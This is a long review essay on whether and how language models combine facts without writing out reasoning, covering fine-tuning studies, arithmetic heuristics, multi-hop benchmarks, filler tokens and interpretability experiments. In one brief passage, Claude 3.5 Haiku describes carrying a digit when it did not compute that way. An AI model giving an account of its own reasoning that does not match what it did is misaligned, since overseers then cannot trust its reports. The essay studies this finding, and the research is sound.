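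They also suggested that developers concentrate on text that demonstrates procedures, instead of trying to cover every case. But a high influence score isn't enough reason to choose a text, because the examples that influenced a model most in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next (*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, 2026).

### Learning what no document states

Sometimes no single training document contains the answer. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between "City 50337" and cities covered in its earlier training. One gave the distance to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. All these cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so its location couldn't be guessed from a nearby city. A person with a globe could draw a circle around each city at the stated distance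 and see that the circles cross at Paris.

Treutlein and colleagues then asked the model to name the city without including any of the distances in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning. Across five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average. It also assigned a 57 per cent probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, a task that requires a second step from the city to its cuisine.

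In another task, the model was trained on individual input-output pairs from 19 simple functions with meaningless names. One pair might show that a function turns 19 into 6, but no example gave the rule (divide by 3 and round down). After training, the model could write definitions in code for most of the simpler functions and work backwards from output to input. This worked even for functions like x + 883, whose definition and values are unlikely to have been common in its earlier training. The model struggled with functions that both multiply and add. It was also weak at combining functions, although the training had included examples of combining other ones. When it had to apply one function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

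GPT-3.5 did worse when up to 200 of the examples were in its prompt instead of its training data. Treutlein and colleagues infer that it learned the hidden facts during fine-tuning, rather than recalling the examples and deducing the facts when asked. A likely reason is that the model could already estimate distances from Paris. Treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris lowers the loss on every statement at once, while memorizing a distance lowers it on only one.

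These conditions favoured the model, which had thousands of examples on one narrow topic and usually a fixed name to attach the answer to. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the model identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, but two models of undisclosed design are weak evidence about the effect of scale.

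An influence estimate for "City 50337 is Paris" could at best list many distances that each contributed a little. Ruis and colleagues also found that their models depended less on each individual document when answering mathematics questions than when answering factual ones.

### Inside a single sum

Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters can complete "226 − 68 =" in one forward pass, without writing out any steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether it used a general method or had memorized the answers. They replaced parts of the network's activations with activations from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured which replacements changed the answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons (individual processing units) per layer, roughly 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to get most problems right.

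Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of the important neurons to a simple rule. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. No single neuron picks out 158, but each adds a little to the scores of the numbers that fit its rule, and 158 ends up with the highest total. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

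They tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On sums where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other sums. The model could often still get the answer using the remaining rules. In Pythia, an older model whose developers published copies from different stages of training, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage tested. The rules had accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

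Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, also uses rules in parallel, and the sum 36 + 59 shows how they can combine:

- One path estimates the size. It treats the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrives at a total somewhere near 92.
- Another path handles only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
- The two results together leave 95, since 85 and 105 are too far from the estimate.

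Neither path carries a 1. But when researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of addition, and separately learned to do the sum.

The last-digit rule covers only one pair of digits, but the model can use it wherever that pair needs adding, even in questions that don't look like sums. The same internal feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" one, the prediction changed to 1998, which is the wrong year but has the last digit that the new rule requires.

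### Procedures built from rules

Other researchers describe the same kind of calculation as an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that they add by rotating around it, much as one adds hours on a clock. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module that uses several circles at once. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum leaves remainders of 0, 4 and 4 when divided by 2, 5 and 10. Those remainders fit 4 as well as 14, so the module needs more information to determine the sum's size, just as Claude's last-digit path needs the estimate.

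"Procedure" and "bundle of narrow rules" mostly describe different levels of the same process. Ruis and colleagues studied what shapes a series of written steps, while Nikankin and colleagues studied how a network computes one step. A model can learn from worked examples to work out the brackets in (7 − 4) × 7 first, and still use a bundle of narrow rules to get 7 − 4 = 3. Similarly, people adding in columns follow a procedure but recall the single-digit sums from memory.

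The two descriptions do conflict when they predict different failures. Column addition works for numbers of any length, whereas a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 15,000. Llama 3 also got some sums wrong within the range that Nikankin and colleagues tested. It didn't lack relevant rules for these sums, but on average the rules added slightly less to the right answer's score than they did on sums it got right. A correct algorithm, carried out properly, wouldn't fail in this way. Nikankin and colleagues also regard the circular representations as only part of a larger mixture of rules, so they disagree with Kantamneni and Tegmark about how much of the addition a single algorithm performs.

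Networks can still learn general methods. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network only on six-digit addition and worked out the algorithm it had learned. They then copied it into a larger network, which reused the addition circuits when it learned subtraction. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes models that learned invented algorithms from Python examples alone and could then use them in other programming languages, which would be hard to do with rules tied to Python's wording.

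The way a model splits its input into tokens may affect which kind of method it learns. Llama 3 reads 226 as one token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that column addition needs. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model reading numbers digit by digit might work differently.

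## Can a model join two facts without writing out the steps?

To answer the radon question without writing out the steps, a model must recall Tesla's age at death and then use it to recall an element. In 2022 there was good evidence that models were bad at this and that making them bigger didn't help. By September 2026 the best model could sometimes manage four or five steps. How much to trust either finding depends on which other explanations each experiment ruled out.

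### A gap that did not close

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this problem the compositionality gap, which they measured as the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those whose two halves it gets right. They wrote 17 types of two-hop question about celebrities, 8,693 in all. One type asked for the telephone calling code of the country a person came from, and another for the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the person's birth year. They put these questions to GPT-3 models of several sizes, and also asked the two halves of each question separately. If a model gets both halves right for 1,000 questions but answers only 600 of the full questions correctly, its gap is 40 per cent. The measure leaves out questions where the model gets either half wrong, so a missing fact is not counted as a failure to combine facts.

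The gap stayed at roughly 40 per cent as models grew to 175 billion parameters. Larger models recalled more facts and answered more two-hop questions correctly, but they still failed on about the same proportion of the two-hop questions whose facts they could recall.

In newer models the gap shrinks as size increases. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it on four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author and giving the Spanish for the opposite of an English word. It fell from 72 per cent in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39 per cent in the one with 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family it fell from 74 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 49 per cent at 32 billion. But each increase in size helped less than the one before, and Llama's 405-billion model, in a version trained to follow instructions, did no better than the 70-billion one. The gap also varied widely by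 task, from 20 to 100 per cent across 18 tasks for a 3-billion Llama model, and doing well on a task's separate steps did not predict doing well on the combination.

Some small models appear to do better than this. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of well-known facts. They got nearly all the individual facts right, and 11 or 12 of the combined questions. A Llama model of about the same size had failed on 72 per cent of Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions. When the three models failed, they often gave the bridge entity, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. But one of the 20 chains, from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, can be completed without the middle step because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

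### Taking away the shortcuts

A model might correctly answer that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born without ever working out that the year was 1984. Johansson is American, so her name often appears near "United States", and "United States" is a fair guess for almost any question whose answer is a country. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called SOCRATES to address both shortcuts.

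To stop models from using a direct association, the researchers searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and dropped every question whose first and last items appeared in the same document. They used public collections because the models' own training text is mostly secret, but the strongest results held up when they extended the check to the whole web through Google. To catch guessing, they asked each question again without the key information, as in "Who hosted the Olympics in the year the person was born?" If a model still gave the right answer, they didn't count the question for that model. They also excluded replies in which the model wrote out the bridge entity first, because those tested written reasoning.

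That left 7,232 questions. Of the 41 models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best, but correctly answered only 8.4 and 7.6 per cent of the questions for which they could recall each fact separately. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it answered 92.8 per cent correctly. It could evidently recall the facts and interpret the questions, but it usually couldn't combine the facts without writing out the steps.

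The overall figures hide a sharp division:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

A question with a country as its bridge might ask for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is. One with a year might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. About 96 per cent of the SOCRATES questions have a year as the bridge, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on years. If most of the questions had used countries instead, the same models would have looked good at latent reasoning. The 80 per cent figure rests on only 166 country questions, because the filter removed most of the others. A person or university often appears in the same document as facts about its country.

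Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about countries together. Writers often mention a place, then its country, then something about that country, but they have little reason to go from an actor to her birth year to that year's Nobel laureate.

Yang and colleagues also checked the celebrity questions from 2022. The first and last items appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection for 85 per cent of the questions, and for all of the questions about capitals. One shared document doesn't prove that a model used the association. But when they built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of questions and none of the precautions, average scores were about three times as high. If shortcuts helped GPT-3 in the same way, its true gap was wider than 40 per cent.

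For one model, OLMo 7B, the researchers had all the training text in the order the model read it, so they could confirm that the first and last items never appeared in the same stretch of text. For 110 two-hop questions, OLMo knew both facts at some stage of training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered only 13 of them correctly, but in 12 of those cases it learned both facts before it began to answer the question. We would expect this order if the model were combining the facts, though 12 cases are not many.

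### Invented facts

A filter removes only the shortcuts that researchers think to look for. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay comes from a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 such trios, with 30 wordings of each question and answer so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences. For 450 of the trios, the training also included the two-hop question (which city does Russ's spouse come from?) and its answer, with and without written steps. This gave the models plenty of practice at the task, so unfamiliarity with it couldn't explain a failure on the other 243 trios.

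All four models could recall the single facts and did well when they wrote out the steps, but without the steps their accuracy was no better than chance. An accuracy score can miss partial learning, so Balesni and colleagues also looked at the loss for Llama and Qwen. Both models gave the right city no higher probability than a city taken at random from the other test answers.

Two attempts to fix this also failed. One trained the first fact of each trio into Llama's lower layers and the second into higher layers, so that a single forward pass would reach them in the right order. Order was probably not the whole problem, because if facts are stored in layers at random, about half the pairs should be in the right order even without this training, and accuracy should have been near 50 per cent. The other attempt rewarded the model during training for forming the bridge entity in a middle layer.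 It learned to do this for the trios it was trained on, but not for new ones.

Llama did better when Balesni and colleagues made the task easier. It answered some of the questions when both facts about Russ and Hay were in the same training document. This is weak evidence of composition, because the name Russ then comes shortly before the name Showing, and the model can learn to associate them directly. Llama also succeeded without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with ten irrelevant trios. It only had to combine the facts in this test, not recall them, so its success shows that it can combine facts when they are in the prompt.

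The most informative version paired an invented fact with a real one. Llama learned that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, and had already learned in pre-training that Martin Odersky created Scala. No text had connected Nadia with Odersky. Across 17 small sets of invented facts, the model correctly answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without written steps. It had learned only about 65 per cent of the real facts, so it answered roughly three in ten of the questions for which it had learned both facts. Balesni and colleagues consider this definitive evidence that the model is capable of latent two-hop reasoning, even if unreliably.

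One of the paper's example facts is that the person was born in Finland, which a model might guess because Virtanen is a Finnish surname. But a surname doesn't reveal a favourite programming language, so guessing from the name could explain only part of the result.

Nobody has established why one real fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may learn "Hay" as an answer and as a starting point without connecting the two. They also warn against generalizing from either result. A model that fails on invented facts may still combine real ones, and success on real facts may come from documents that already link them.

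### Newer models and longer chains

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, measured how newer models do on real facts in the post that the radon question comes from. The models had to answer immediately. These are the percentages they got right:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60 | 34 |

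A model could score up to 5 per cent on these questions by guessing, so GPT-4's three-hop result is no better than chance, while Gemini's is far better. With four hops, performance was near chance. Greenblatt cautioned that Gemini might have done some hidden reasoning before it answered, so the Claude result, though lower, is safer evidence.

Gemini's scores also depended on filler tokens, meaningless text such as the numbers from 1 to 300, which Greenblatt put between the question and the answer. These raised its score on two-hop questions from 46 to 60 per cent, and *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a rise from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop questions.

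Filler tokens, such as a count to 300, can help a model name an element because the network runs all its layers at every token, including the filler, and can use that computation to work on the question. Later tokens can then draw on the results. The filler allows more parallel computation but adds no layers, and unlike a chain of thought it doesn't put the bridge entity into the text. Repeating the question has a similar effect. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45 to 51 per cent, and stating the problem several times in the prompt raised it by a similar amount. One likely reason is that a model reads from left to right, so only when the question is repeated can it process the start using information from the end.

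Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment by Lanham and colleagues in which replacing written reasoning with filler, in this case rows of dots, didn't help earlier models. Brauer and colleagues ran their own tests on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models whose parameters are public, so no company could have added a hidden reasoning step. On questions such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61 to 70 per cent and Kimi's from 69 to 75. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as you would expect if the model uses the extra tokens to work on what it has just read. Qwen 3, a model of similar size, gained a little from filler on the letter questions and nothing on sums.

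### A bet on Euler and uranium

In 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao opened a prediction market on this ability, where people trade on whether something will happen and the price serves as a probability. In *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, on Manifold, Gao asked whether by 2026 a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, without writing out the steps. Gao asked people not to post the answer, in case future models trained on it.

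His rules required the model to be a recognizable transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It had to reply without writing out any steps, and its most probable reply had to be right. The rules excluded models trained on questions that combine unrelated facts, and prompts that contained examples of such questions. The problem differs slightly from a two-hop question because neither fact depends on the other, so a model can look up both at once and then add the numbers.

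The deadline passed without a verdict, and in September 2026 the market was still open at 68 per cent. Models released before the deadline could answer some questions of this kind. With filler, DeepSeek V3 correctly added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 24 per cent of the time, and Kimi K2 did so about 35 per cent of the time. But Brauer and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, which Gao's rules forbid, and Greenblatt's questions were mostly a different task. Traders who bet on "yes" therefore seem to have been right about the ability in general, but they may never be able to show it for this sum under Gao's rules.

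### GPT-6 Astra

The largest reported improvement came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times per model and telling both models to answer without reasoning. Astra was never worse than Sol and often much better.

One group of prompts shows what happens as a chain gets longer. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person a certain city's airport is named after, and each version in the table describes that city with one more step than the version above.

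| How the prompt identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the fall from 62 to 20 per cent probably comes from the length of the chain. The 20 per cent score may not be evidence of reasoning at all. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves about seven likely elements, and a blind guess among seven would be right 14 per cent of the time. Four right answers out of 20 aren't clearly better than that, although the higher scores are.

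When one or more of the facts are fairly rare, Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. He made up many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized them. OpenAI's interface showed that the model used no reasoning tokens, and Astra's failures on the hardest questions also suggest that it wasn't writing out the steps in hidden text. But he describes the study as unsystematic. Running one prompt 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but gives little evidence of how many other questions it could answer.

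Models have also become better at solving math problems without writing out the steps. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* found that Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take people about 3.5 minutes, and that the length of problem models could solve at this rate had been doubling every nine months. According to Subramani, early indications for Astra were around 30 minutes, far above that trend. He first suspected that Astra had trained on the problems, so he wrote new ones.

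Astra may also have a different architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that it uses recurrent depth, running some layers more than once for each token. This could help when the second fact sits in an earlier layer than the first, because a looped network can go through that layer again. Subramani now leans towards this explanation. An experiment by Kohli and colleagues in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives it some support, because their looped networks could follow longer chains when run for more loops.

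According to Fortune, OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping. Subramani says the company attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, but he objects that this isn't an explanation, since something must allow the extra look-ups. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka leaves open whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning. Astra and Sol presumably differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't settle the question.

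### Why the scores rose

Better recall must account for some of the rise, but the models have also got better at combining facts. If GPT-4 failed only when it couldn't recall one of the facts, its 9.7 per cent on two-hop questions would mean that it could recall only about 31 per cent of the single facts, since 0.31 × 0.31 is roughly 0.097. That is hard to believe of a model trained on a large part of the web, when the facts are things like atomic numbers. The three large models in *ImplicitHop* also failed on between 36 and 63 per cent of questions whose facts they could recall.

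Size probably makes less difference than one might expect to how well a model joins facts without writing out the steps. In SOCRATES, GPT-4o beat its smaller version by 6.7 percentage points and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Flash by 2.4, but the gaps were much larger when the models wrote out their reasoning. The Llama results levelled off as the models got larger. None of these studies covers the newest models, whose developers changed the training data and methods as well as the size.

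Exposure to linked facts fits more of the evidence. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, small models trained from scratch scored up to 78 per cent on new two-hop questions about people who had appeared in linked facts during pre-training. They scored about 1 per cent for people who hadn't, and a model six times as large did no better. If the same holds for large models, it would explain why they combine facts better when the link is a country than when it is a year, and why they fail to combine two invented facts but do better when one is familiar. The study used invented people and only two kinds of relationship, so it can't show to what extent ordinary text has the same effect.

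Exposure could also mean that developers have trained recent models on puzzles of this type, which would make the results less impressive. Yang and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models they tested had been trained on data made from databases of facts, but thought it very unlikely because the models did so badly without written steps. That argument doesn't apply to a model that scores 60 per cent.

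Shortcuts left in the questions seem the weakest explanation for the rise, although they inflated many of the early scores. People rarely write about the element whose atomic number matches an inventor's age at death, and probably nobody has written about Subramani's chain from Einstein to an airport. *ImplicitHop* screened its questions for direct links and still found success rates well above those on SOCRATES, though its mix of questions was different.

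The improvement up to Gemini 3 Pro most likely came from models recalling facts more reliably and having seen more text that links them. For Astra, looping is also a serious possibility. Repeating Balesni and colleagues' first experiment on Astra would help distinguish these explanations. If Astra learned the two invented facts from separate documents and could then name the birthplace of Russ's spouse, prior exposure to Russ and Hay could not explain its success.

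## What happens inside the network when it joins two facts?

If a model works out "radon" from Tesla's age at death, its activations should represent the number 86 before it answers, and changing that representation to 79 should change the answer to "gold". Researchers have tested both predictions on similar questions.

A model keeps separate activations for each token of the input, and every layer updates all of them. Part of each layer, called attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The prediction comes from the last token's activations in the final layer. With the logit lens, researchers apply the model's final step to activations from a middle layer and see which tokens rank highest. If "86" is among them, it is readable at that layer. With activation patching, which Nikankin and colleagues used on sums, researchers replace some of the activations and see whether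 the answer changes.

### The bridge first, then the answer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge entity in six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. Before testing each model, they removed the questions it could still answer with part of the first hop missing, as in "the spouse of Imagine is". A model that completes that prompt with "Yoko Ono" is probably not identifying the song's performer first.

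They read the activations with Patchscopes, a method related to the logit lens. It copies activations into a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions, and lets the model write the next entry. If the model writes about John Lennon, the activations contained information that identifies him.

When the models answered correctly, the bridge was readable at the end of the first hop (the word "Imagine") in 46 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In the 32-layer Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, it first became readable around layer 9 on average, and the answer became readable at the last word of the question around layer 13 or 14. Biran and colleagues usually found signs of information passing between the two words in the middle layers. In some cases, the model lost the answer when they blocked that connection for seven layers at a time. So early layers seem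 to identify Lennon, middle layers pass the result on, and later layers look up his spouse. Researchers had already traced a similar sequence in small networks trained from scratch.

This order could explain why a model that has learned both facts still fails to combine them, because it may identify Lennon too late to look up his spouse. The bridge was still readable in 41 to 78 per cent of these failures. In four of the six models, it formed later than on the questions they answered correctly, by three layers in Llama 3 8B.

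If the model fails because a step happens too late, a second pass through the earlier layers should help. In a method they call back-patching, Biran and colleagues took activations from a later layer, put them back at the same word in an earlier layer, and let the run continue. This corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the word, without adding any information about Lennon or his wife.

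But they counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Some successes may be luck, and nobody knew in advance which pair would work, so the figures are best read as an upper limit on what reprocessing could repair. The looping reported for GPT-6 Astra would give every token roughly this kind of second pass.

### Right answers with no readable bridge

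In a quarter to a half of the correct cases, Patchscopes did not find the bridge at the end of the first hop. The bridge may have been there undetected, or the model may have reached the answer without it.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found evidence that models sometimes join two facts without first producing the intermediate answer. They applied the logit lens to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions it answered correctly. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, such as "bogus", the English opposite ("authentic") appeared before the Spanish word ("auténtico"). But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, such as 1942 for Martin Scorsese, who directed *Cape Fear*, the year appeared without any detectable trace of the director.

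In 82 per cent of examples, the intermediate result either was clearly readable, ranking first or second among all tokens at some layer, or never reached the top ten. The model produced right answers both ways, and it was only slightly more accurate on tasks where the intermediate result was easier to read. The form of the task didn't determine which kind of processing the model used. In "add, then double", for example, whether the intermediate number was readable depended on whether the model had to add 10 or 100.

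Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that whether a model uses a bridge, or intermediate answer, depends on how it represents words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. For some tasks, a single arrow leads from every starting word to roughly the right answer. They fitted one arrow per task on 100 examples and checked it on the rest. The better the arrow fitted, the weaker the signs of a bridge, and the quality of the fit accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in those signs between tasks. Four other models gave similar results. A model may therefore treat a familiar combination as a single relation, and use two steps for combinations that it can't represent so simply.

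We should be cautious about the cases with no bridge. The researchers searched only for the first token of each name, so they could have missed a director represented in some other way. Their prompts also gave ten example pairs without mentioning directors, to avoid pushing the model towards two steps. A question about "the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*" might have produced a bridge. They also judged an arrow by how closely it pointed towards the answer, so an arrow that points towards years in general might score well for every film.

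When the bridge was readable, it also had some effect on the model's answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick took activations from a run in which the model was finding the German for one word's opposite, and put them into a run in which it had to find the Spanish for another word's opposite. The second run's original answer became much less likely, and the Spanish for the first word's opposite became somewhat more likely, as expected if the activations carried that opposite. The effects were smaller on questions about companies and on examples with no readable bridge.

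### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a network works through a longer chain in order, the first bridge should appear first and the answer last. Liu and colleagues tested this with questions of up to four hops on Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. They applied Patchscopes to the name where the chain starts and to the last word of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each result first became readable in Llama 3, for questions it answered correctly.

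| Length of chain | First bridge, at the starting name | Answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-hop questions, the answer became readable at an earlier layer than even the first bridge. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They didn't find it on two-hop questions, so it doesn't contradict Biran and colleagues' results, but it is evidence against extending their account to longer chains. The evidence is less clear for GPT-J, where the answer to four-hop questions became readable at layer 9.5 on average, after the first bridge at layer 5.4.

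Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve many things associated with the question's words, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects among them. They compare the early answer to an intuition, though it could also be little more than a good guess, since a question that asks for a continent has only a few possible answers.

To test whether the early answer mattered, Liu and colleagues corrupted activations in the early layers. In GPT-J, corrupting them at the last few words reduced the probability of the right answer more than corrupting them at the starting name. In Llama 3, corrupting the last few words had much less effect than corrupting the starting name. So Llama 3, which had the clearest inversion, seems to have depended less on its early answer. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Yao and colleagues, in which models could still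 answer some multi-hop questions after their knowledge of the first hop had been removed. That is hard to explain if every answer has to pass through the bridge.

A long chain doesn't always produce an inversion. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. They read its activations with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that accounts for differences in how layers represent the same word. The number 21 ranked first about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 about 8 per cent later, and 49 only in the final layers. A model has probably never read anything that links 4 and 17 directly to 49, so it would have little to recall early, whereas text about films and countries contains many more such links.

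### Having the bridge and using it

The bridge between two facts may be readable in a model's activations yet have no effect on its answer. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with passages in Spanish and other languages. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" was readable in its activations whatever the task. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was using the changed representation only to name the author.

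To show that a model uses a bridge, researchers therefore have to replace the bridge with another and get the model to give the answer that matches the new bridge. Losing the old answer isn't enough, because almost any damage to the activations could cause that. Researchers also have to check that the replacement doesn't already contain the new answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin". They first built an approximate copy of the model from components that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced which components led to the answer. One path went from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Then they changed the corresponding activations in the real model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened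 "Texas" and made the model name other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" activations with those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The copy also contained a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, alongside the route through Texas. Such a shortcut is plausible because both are large Texan cities and texts often mention them together. The Sacramento answer shows that the later layers can use the state to choose a capital, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much from the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as selected successes, and their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

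Gurnee and colleagues ran the test on more questions. Their lens assigns each word a direction in the activations, based on how small changes at a given layer affect what the model later writes, averaged over a thousand prompts. They can then swap one word's direction for another's and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers swap "spider" for "ant", it answers 6, although neither animal is named in the prompt.

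They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time choosing the new bridge at random from the same category. The answer matching the new bridge ranked first in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might have contained a little of "6", in which case the exchange would have supplied the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers and compared where in the network each change took effect. Changes to the bridge took effect about 17 per cent earlier than changes to the answer, which suggests that the model used the bridge before it had worked out the answer.

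The 30 per cent of trials that failed are harder to interpret, because the model may have taken a direct route on those questions or the exchange may have been too weak. In a related experiment, the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers that did appear in the prompt, and asked for different facts about them. The right new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. Some of the two-hop failures are probably also due to a weak exchange. The lens can also represent only single-token concepts, so it may capture some bridges badly.

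That experiment also suggests that models can reuse a bridge. The same swap of France for China could change the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. If the network had stored each combination as a separate relation, we would not expect one swap to change all three.

Most of the bridge's representation in the activations may have little effect on the answer. For 90 two-hop questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of the bridge without their lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They then split it into the part the lens could capture and the rest. The captured part was usually only 10 to 15 per cent of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they stopped the swap from affecting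 the captured part. A method that detects a bridge in the activations may therefore be detecting a part that the later layers hardly use.

The researchers deleted the ten strongest of these representations at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while its scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging the sentiment of a text barely changed. Deleting ten concepts at every token probably removes more than the bridge, so this is weaker evidence about the bridge than the exchanges are. Because Sonnet 4.5 got almost all of these questions right without any intervention, neither result shows what happens on questions as hard as those in SOCRATES.

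### Reading the filler

Filler tokens, which raise some models' scores, also give researchers more token positions to examine. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the filler dots between question and answer while DeepSeek V3 added the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten and carbon. They could read one number in the first few dots and the other in later ones. When the model got the sum right, the total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer.

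When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were still readable but the total was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them. Neither lookup depends on the other here, unlike in the failure Biran and colleagues describe, where the model may be unable to retrieve the second fact by the time the bridge has formed.

The dots also changed how information reached the answer. Without them, the position where DeepSeek gives its answer directed up to 16 per cent of its attention to the question. With dots, that fell to 3 or 4 per cent at the same layer, while up to 18 per cent went to the dots, which in turn drew on the question. On systems of equations, the intermediate values formed in the same order through the layers as they did without dots, but they were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its working, each value became readable just before the model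 wrote it down.

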